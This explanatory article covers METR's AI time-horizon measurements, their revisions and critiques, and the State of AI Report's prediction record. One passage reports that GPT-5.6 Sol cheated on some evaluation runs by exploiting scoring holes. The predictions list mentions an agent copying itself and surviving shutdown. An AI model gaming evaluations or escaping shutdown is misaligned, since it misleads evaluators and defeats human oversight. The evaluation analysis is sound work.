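β = log 4 ÷ log(719 ÷ 70) = 1.386 ÷ 2.329 ≈ 0.6

With that slope, the curve makes the following predictions.

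| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The two horizons differ by a factor of ten because the curve is shallow. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would have been three hours. The last row is an extrapolation because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

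Taken literally, the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks could also change the result considerably.

### Calculating the interval

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. METR randomly draws as many task families as the original data contains, with repeats allowed, then does the same for the tasks in each family and the runs on each task. It then recalculates the weights and fits the curve again. Repeating this many times produces a range of horizons, and the confidence interval covers the middle 95% of them.

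With 80 families, each one is missing from about 37% of the resamples. This matters most for the strongest models because few families contain very long tasks, and leaving one of those out can remove much of the evidence about where a strong model starts to fail.

METR says the interval often extends a factor of two in each direction, and it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, so the interval doesn't account for errors in them. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

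### Fitting the trend

To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the models that were state of the art when they came out.

A simplified calculation of the doubling time uses only two models. In TH1.1, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 61, or 5.9 doublings, in 29 months, so it doubled about every 4.9 months.

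The fit assumes exponential growth. METR tested this assumption on the models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It also rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. Without such a sign, small differences in the data would lead to very different predictions of where growth will stop.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

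METR's first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. For TH1.1, METR removed 15 of them, added 73 and revised 53 others, changing the task, its human completion time or both. The table shows how the time horizons of six models changed, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
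| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Nearly all the new values lie within the old intervals. The exception in the table is the later GPT-4, whose new value of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0.

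AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher behind the method, opened with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Later the same month, TH1.1 raised that estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes.

METR also switched its testing software from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. On the old tasks, this lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, the results were almost the same. METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

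The revision made recent progress look faster, because older models' horizons fell while newer models' rose. The calculation for GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives a doubling time of 6.2 months with the TH1 values and 4.9 months with the revised ones. METR's own fits also gave shorter doubling times after the revision.

| Period | Doubling time in TH1 | Doubling time in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
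| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In the TH1 fit, the time horizon doubles every 165 days (interval 129 to 211), which means it grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. In the TH1.1 fit, it doubles every 131 days (interval 107 to 161), or grows by a factor of 6.9 a year. The two fits use slightly different sets of models, and their intervals overlap.

The figure since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and kept their TH1 values in the new trend. Because the GPT-4 horizons fell, the revised data show slower growth before 2023 and faster growth afterward. A single straight line fits the revised data slightly less well.

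METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid rules for selecting them. Many were HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks too late for the original paper. The new suite is still better for measuring strong models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its horizon in TH1 to 2.3 times in TH1.1. But the faster trend since 2023 depends partly on which tasks were ready.

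### The regularization mistake

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Until then, its program had maximized this quantity for each model:

10 × log-likelihood − β²

The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty, a technique called regularization, to stop a program from choosing extreme values when there is little data. METR's penalty made every curve slightly shallower than the data supported.

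A shallower curve can raise or lower the 50% horizon, depending on where most of the evidence lies. If a strong model passes 66% of four-hour tasks, the fitted curve has to stay close to that point. It then falls to 50% at about 12 hours with a slope of 0.6, and at about 15 hours with a shallower slope of 0.5. For tasks shorter than four hours, the shallower curve is lower, so the 80% horizon drops from 72 minutes to 57.

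A weak model fails most of its tasks. If it passes only 34% of four-minute tasks, its curve reaches 50% at some shorter task length. A shallower curve rises more slowly as tasks get shorter, so the horizon falls from 80 seconds to 64. METR found the same pattern in its real data, where the penalty had generally raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and lowered the 80% horizons of all models.

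The correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR kept the penalty in its code but replaced the 10 with 100,000, so the penalty no longer has any practical effect.

The doubling times METR published in January predate the correction. They are probably a little too short, because the mistake exaggerated the difference between weak and strong models. If GPT-5's horizon were 20% lower, for instance, the doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be 5.2 months instead of 4.9. The mistake therefore affects individual horizons more than the trend.

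### The 16-hour limit and GPT-5.6 Sol

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. The suite was nearly saturated, and METR can't pinpoint a model's time horizon without enough tasks that the model fails.

The shape of the curve makes the problem worse. With a slope of 0.6, a model that passes 60% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 31 hours, and one that passes 70% has a horizon of about 66 hours. If there were ten tasks of that length, passing seven instead of six would roughly double the model's horizon.

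In June, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest figure must come from counting those runs as failures and the highest from counting them as successes. The middle one probably comes from leaving them out. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust.

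Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a hole in the scoring program. Leaving it out could make the horizon too long, because models may cheat more often on tasks they find hard, and the remaining tasks would then be easier than the full set. For a chart of how much work AI can complete, counting cheating as failure is the most defensible choice, because a model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it gives only a cautious estimate of what the model could do.

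The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest. A horizon that doubled every four months would take about a year and a half to grow that much. The difference in success rates could be much smaller. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6's, an 11-hour horizon would mean passing 55% of eight-hour tasks, and a 270-hour horizon would mean passing 89%. Changing the scores of about a third of the runs would move the model from the lower horizon to the higher one.

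### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from its new task suite, TH2. The suite's much longer tasks should help METR find where strong models start to fail. But Newsroom America describes the human completion times for the new tasks as estimates, so the suite probably relies even more on judgments about how long people would take.

The doubling time in the update is about 3.6 months (110 days), between TH1.1's figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Because the tasks have changed, comparing these figures doesn't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since January.

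The update also includes a new index called MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe how they model it in one appendix and their checks on the time horizons in another, so readers shouldn't treat an MCI score as another way of writing a horizon in hours.

Models did worse on TH2's open-ended judgment tasks than on coding. They failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

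Newsroom America links the gap to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works well in coding and math, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written critically about claims for AI, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results didn't surprise him.

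METR's usual method doesn't suit such tasks well because it needs a human completion time and a clear pass-or-fail result. METR's researchers had to grade the results of the evaluation-design task themselves. Their grades depend on what they consider useful, and grading takes much more work than running a scoring program.

Success rates from inside an AI company also indicate how much the choice of tasks matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

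Putting these numbers into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, if every task is treated as taking the midpoint time of its range on a logarithmic scale. That is a doubling time of roughly five months, close to METR's. The horizon is much shorter than the 16 hours at which METR's chart becomes unreliable. The calculation is very rough because it uses only two points for each month, and OpenAI estimated both the human times and the success rates. The agents' success rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

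## What the time-horizon chart can and cannot show

METR's time horizon turns a set of success rates into a number of hours, which readers can grasp quickly but also easily misread. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, wrote a note for METR about the method's limitations. He stood by the core results, but thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

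### Common misreadings

A 12-hour horizon refers to hours of human work, though some readers still take it to mean that an AI agent can work alone for 12 hours. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor (work that has to happen step by step) that a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

A 12-hour horizon does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task, or that AI can do a corresponding share of jobs. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 fails about a third of four-hour tasks and nearly a fifth of one-hour tasks. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect.

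In May 2026, after METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm on social media, the AI critic Gary Marcus raised the same issue in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objected that 50% success does not show whether a model is reliable and that the chart covers only software tasks. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons followed a similar trend but were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

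Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. Even if the model needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix. To estimate how much a model speeds up research, someone would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

Small differences between models' time-horizon estimates mean little. Kwa sees no point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Lee quotes David Rein, another METR researcher, on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." That estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

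### Other ways to calculate the same horizon

When METR explained its regularization mistake in March 2026, it also tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose result was the most sensitive to assumptions because the model was then closest to the edge of the task suite.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
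| Published method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

In the second row, the model's 50% horizon fell by a quarter even though METR gave it better results than it had achieved. Without the few failures on very short tasks, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. METR tried 11 alternatives, several of which tolerate such failures. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

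METR then checked how well each method predicted a model's results on a task family left out of the calculation. A version that uses the same slope for all models did best, ahead of the published method, which gives each model its own slope.

The third row leaves out the 34 public tasks. This changed most models' 50% horizons by at most 5% to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its five problems, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, compared with 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

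Errors in the human times inflate the horizons of strong models in particular. The longest listed times tend to be overestimates, so a model that passes those tasks gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and projected the relationship back to zero error. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder test, capping all tasks at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

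Even the lowest 50% figure in the table is inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. But most of METR's tests lowered the figure, so 12 hours is probably too high, even for this set of tasks.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned a more basic assumption of METR's method, that difficulty rises steadily with task length. They found that difficulty barely rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both moves cover the same distance on METR's chart.

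The new method mostly changes the estimates for models of GPT-4's generation, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates are outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than their own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability on its tasks than of time. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, because a model's release date isn't used to calculate its horizon.

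### Too few tasks where it matters

In 2025 the time horizons of the best models rose from about one hour to about four. METR's first task suite had only 14 tasks in that range, which critics considered far too few to support the conclusions people were drawing about AI timelines or competition between companies.

For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but none of the six that took two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. METR's curve put the model's time horizon at about an hour, but a different six tasks of that length could have produced a noticeably higher figure.

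The topics of the tasks are public even where the tasks aren't, so a developer could buy or generate similar practice problems. This could happen without any intent to cheat, since companies already train their models heavily on programming and cybersecurity. Kwa accepts much of this. Developers can train on anything that a program can score, so to avoid overestimating real performance, METR would need tasks more realistic than the developers' own training problems, and such tasks are hard to make.

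Running the same tasks more often adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of eight tasks.

METR responded by adding longer tasks in TH1.1 and again in TH2. Models improved so fast that TH1.1 soon had the same problem at longer time horizons.

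The shortage of tasks is a serious objection to any single model's horizon but a weaker one to the trend, because the trend draws on many models and on tasks that take from one second to 30 hours. In the original paper, METR found that the growth rate from 2023 to 2025, measured without the very short tasks, was within 11% of the rate since 2019 on the full set.

Critics have also reproduced the trend from each model's overall pass rate, without looking at which tasks it passed. That suggests the horizon adds little information to an ordinary benchmark score. It doesn't make the growth an illusion, though, because a model that passes more tasks extends the straight line only if it is released at the right time.

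### How realistic the tasks are

Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, arguing that people can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart. METR did not comment before publication, although Kwa's note covers several of the same points.

Witkin begins with differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, and the agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks penalize a single mistake or limit the agent's resources, and the environment usually changes only when the agent acts on it. METR rated its tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

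The 30% figure comes from a March 2025 paper, so it is out of date as a measure of current models. The objection has held up better, since models still did worse on TH2's judgment tasks than on coding. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal may change during a project, and colleagues may not agree afterward on whether the work was good.

Witkin also warns that models may have seen the answers. He estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the first suite were public or had public solutions. He counted task families (21 of the 35 he could identify), so the share of individual tasks could be different. When METR excluded public tasks, most models' horizons hardly changed. This is partly reassuring, but the test can't detect private tasks whose solutions are available elsewhere.

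The chart is even less informative about other kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A model's time horizon has no useful meaning unless longer tasks are harder for it, and in some fields they may not be. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success. Price should roughly reflect hours of work, and Kwa doesn't know why the correlation is missing. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

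### Whose hours the chart uses

Witkin's most damaging evidence concerns how long the tasks took humans. METR's staff recruited people mainly through their professional networks, and he calculates that each task had about three successful attempts. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on a task got the bonus for speed, so he thinks most people earned more by working slowly. That incentive would have been weaker if they could start another paid task as soon as they finished.

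Unfamiliarity with the work probably matters more. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also had contractors work on real problems from its own code, and the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times as fast. If a similar gap applied to a task that METR rates at five hours, an expert on the code involved would need at most one hour.

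Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster but says consistency mattered most. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same.

Witkin replies that the error probably isn't the same for every task. Expertise may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a ten-hour one. If so, the correct times would be closer together, and progress would look slower. The horizon doubled about every 4.5 months between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. By a rough calculation, if METR had overestimated the times for the longest tasks threefold but timed the short ones correctly, the horizon would have doubled about every 5.7 months instead, which is still exponential growth.

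This concern applies most to recent years. Task lengths across the whole chart differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with length has a limited effect on the long-run trend. But METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

Witkin expected the confidence intervals for the human times to be enormous. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty in METR's calculation and found that the models' intervals widened by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

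The reanalysis does not account for the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and correcting this could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, so an independent check would be useful.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

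In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam avoids artificial tasks. In November 2026 he used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how well AI handles actual work inside the two companies. He found that, at 80% success, it completes tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools.

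Naam says that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. These multiples are based on forecasters' estimates for newer models, not on horizons that METR measured. The forecasters had noticed that the 80% horizon doubled with each five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they used this rule to make their estimates. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart at the time was about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure.

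Familiarity with the work could explain much of that remaining gap. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, like the maintainers in METR's comparison and unlike the contractors. Naam mentions this difference and puts it at up to tenfold. But the evidence comes from METR's own code, and nobody knows whether the same ratio holds at OpenAI.

The two sources also measure different things. METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI estimates how often agents complete the work researchers choose to give them. OpenAI's success rates therefore depend on those choices as well as on the models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks.

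Such changes can have a large effect because success varies so much by type of work. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code for finished models (25%). If monitoring increases from 20% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 36% to 47% even though the models haven't improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates for broader categories, which also differ widely: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

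The success rate on delegated tasks could also stay flat while agents get much better, if people always hand over the hardest work they think an agent can manage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers OpenAI's earlier report, notes that researchers were giving agents more complex and longer-running tasks.

Naam also argues that the gap between the forecasts and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The choice of 80% matters a great deal here. The formula that turned OpenAI's four success rates into a 50% horizon also gives an 80% one:

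| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The same four success rates therefore imply rapid growth by one measure and slow growth by the other. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of 15 minutes. If the pattern is real, OpenAI's agents are improving quickly at sometimes completing long tasks, but only slowly at completing short ones reliably.

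Poorly specified tasks could produce the same pattern. If 10% of the tasks people delegate are impossible as written, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam tried to correct for this and says his conclusions hardly change.

His data are better evidence than METR's chart of how far companies can currently rely on agents in AI research, but worse evidence of how fast the models themselves are improving, because the tasks, users and tools also changed.

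### Level, growth rate and extrapolation

Claims about the level, such as "Claude Opus 4.6 can do 12-hour tasks", need the most qualification. The model succeeds about half the time on self-contained software tasks that a program can score and that would take a contractor somewhere between 5 and 66 hours. Someone who knew the code well could be several times faster than the contractor. Kwa, of METR, wrote that he really had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

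The growth rate is much more reliable. On this kind of task, horizons have doubled every four to seven months, depending on the period, and most errors in the human completion times barely change that rate. The claim that growth sped up after 2024 is less certain because it relies on the longest tasks, most of which lack measured human times, and on models near the limit of what the task suite can measure.

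Extrapolations from the chart are even less reliable. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to the TH1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

Even if growth stays exponential, the projected dates vary widely. The next table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about one month of full-time work, starting from three possible horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

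| True horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 12 hours | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 66 hours | July 2026 | November 2026 |

The whole trend constrains the starting value more tightly than one model's interval does, so the extreme dates are less likely than the middle ones. For comparison, Kwa's January note gave 2030, using the slower long-run trend.

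Growth may not stay exponential, either. Some forecasters expect it to speed up, arguing that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. Kwa notes that in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changing how fast growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data to help choose that setting.

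Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time a task takes humans once tasks take longer than a day. Another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes would make horizons jump after a modest improvement in the models, while a steep stretch would slow the growth of horizons.

Very long horizons are also hard to define. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but METR's original tasks are all self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because none of METR's original tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person.

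## The State of AI Report's selections, predictions and self-grading

Nathan Benaich and his team choose the contents of the State of AI Report by judgment, so critics can't recalculate its results as they can with METR, which publishes how it scores its tasks. *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) describes its more than 200 slides as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen". It has no inclusion threshold, so a company that Benaich leaves out has no rule to appeal to. South Korea's science ministry, by contrast, could tell Stanford that eight of the country's models belonged on its list of notable models.

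### Who makes and checks the slides

Benaich wrote the editions from 2018 to 2022 with Ian Hogarth, also an investor. In *State of AI Report*, a July 2026 reference page aimed at language models, Benaich describes himself as the sole author since 2023. But the 2023 edition lists a team of four from his firm, Air Street Capital, and the 2024 edition names two authors. The reference page also gives his own report as the answer to the question "What is the best state of AI report?"

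For the 2026 edition, Benaich advertised for a research assistant to do about 30 days' work for up to $3,000. The job included finding developments, building charts and slides, checking facts and coordinating peer review. The same person could therefore make a slide, check it and arrange its outside review.

The 2023 deck lists 25 reviewers and the 2024 deck lists 12, but only by name, so readers can't tell who checked which claims. One of the 2024 reviewers, Corina Gurau, had worked on the previous edition as an Air Street venture fellow. Reviewers with technical knowledge probably catch many errors, but the process is closer to asking colleagues for comments than to a journal's peer review, in which an editor can reject the work.

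Since 2025 the report has also included its own survey. More than 1,200 AI practitioners answered the first one, and 95% said they used AI at work or at home. That figure is weak evidence about people who don't work with AI.

### Investments in companies on the slides

Air Street invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in AI companies in the United States and Europe. The 2023 and 2024 decks end with a disclosure that the authors are investors or advisers, personally or through funds, in companies whose work they cite. The disclosure doesn't name the companies, so readers have to compare Air Street's online portfolio with the slides. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the report in the style of *The Batch*, refers to "unspecified conflicts of interest".

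The 2026 launch essay is better in this respect because Benaich names some of his investments. The 2024 edition had already featured one of them, the protein design company Profluent, for its gene editors.

Benaich calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. That rules out one kind of influence, but his own fund, Air Street, still gains if readers become more optimistic about the companies it owns. This conflict doesn't prove that his selection is biased. To test for bias, an outsider would need an inclusion threshold in order to check whether Air Street's companies appear more often than others that qualify.

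### How the predictions work

The State of AI Report ends each edition with six to ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. According to its accuracy page, a prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline. Each prediction ends up as a hit, a partial or a miss, and the report explains the grade in a single line. It promises never to edit a prediction's wording after publication or quietly revise a grade.

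A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The event may have been too small, a different company from the one predicted may have caused it, or a number may have come close to the threshold without crossing it. The State of AI Report publishes one success rate that counts only hits and another that counts each partial as half a hit.

| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded | Hits only | With half credit |
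|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 33 | 13 | 23 | 69 | 48% | 57% |

Counting only hits, the overall rate is 33 out of 69, or 48%. Before the 2025 predictions came due, it was 53%.

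The State of AI Report graded two of its 2025 predictions as correct. These were that a major laboratory would return to open models to please the US government, and that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard. The incorrect predictions concerned AI shopping agents, a generative video game on Twitch, and "AI neutrality" as a foreign policy doctrine. The five partly correct predictions concerned scientific discovery by AI agents, an emergency debate at NATO or the UN, an AI-made film, opposition to data centers, and a presidential order against state AI laws.

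The State of AI Report's own breakdown of its predictions by topic stops at the 2024 edition. The next table adds the 2025 predictions, using the topic labels from the report's *AI predictions for 2027*, which lists every prediction with its grade.

| Topic | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Rate with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
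| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Tools and talent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

The State of AI Report concludes that its predictions are better for technology companies than for governments and dealmakers. The success rates fit that view, but most topics contain very few predictions, and the rates depend on how each prediction is classified. For example, the failed prediction that investment in humanoid robots would decline is classified under industry. Moving it to investment would lower that topic's success rate from 38% to 30% and raise industry's to 75%.

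The State of AI Report attributes many of its misses to timing. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report graded this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to export controls. It accepts that a prediction should count as wrong if the event comes after the deadline. Another common mistake was to pick the right trend but the wrong company, as when the report expected Apple's research to drive AI that runs on personal devices.

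### The nine open predictions

The 2026 edition made nine predictions, which the authors plan to grade in 2027:

- Visa or Mastercard introduces a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents.
- A US state requires businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents.
- A US regulator or exchange blames an abnormal stock move on similar orders from retail investors' agents.
- After a month of working for customers, an agent fails at new tasks half as often, although its underlying model hasn't changed.
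- An autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda beats human-led model research, given equal time and compute.
- An AI-led cyberattack steals the complete weights of a closed frontier model.
- A deployed agent copies itself elsewhere and keeps running after the original has shut down.
- US laboratories launch products to defend against cyberattacks by frontier AI.
- "AGI 2027."

The last prediction consists only of "AGI" and a year. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the 2024 deck defines as machines that could match and then exceed human ability across all economically valuable tasks. The prediction doesn't specify whether that definition applies or what evidence would count, so it breaks the report's rule that a prediction should name an event and a threshold.

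### Hits that fell short of their own wording

Six hits don't meet their published conditions, judging by the evidence the authors cite for them.

| Edition | What the prediction required | Evidence for the hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The first model with 10 trillion parameters | Microsoft demonstrated training of models with up to 32 trillion parameters |
| 2021 | AI agents that use transformer-based world models surpass humans in large, rich games | Two systems "make progress in this direction" |
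| 2021 | A small hybrid vision model matches 90.88% accuracy with a tenth of the parameters | A Google model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters |
| 2022 | A leading language model trains on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla | GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, against 1.4 trillion |
| 2023 | An AI-generated song reaches the Billboard Hot 100's top ten or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | An earlier song, and another that reached number 27 in Germany |
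| 2023 | A large AI company acquires a company that makes chips for running models | OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly raising money, and large companies were building their own chips |

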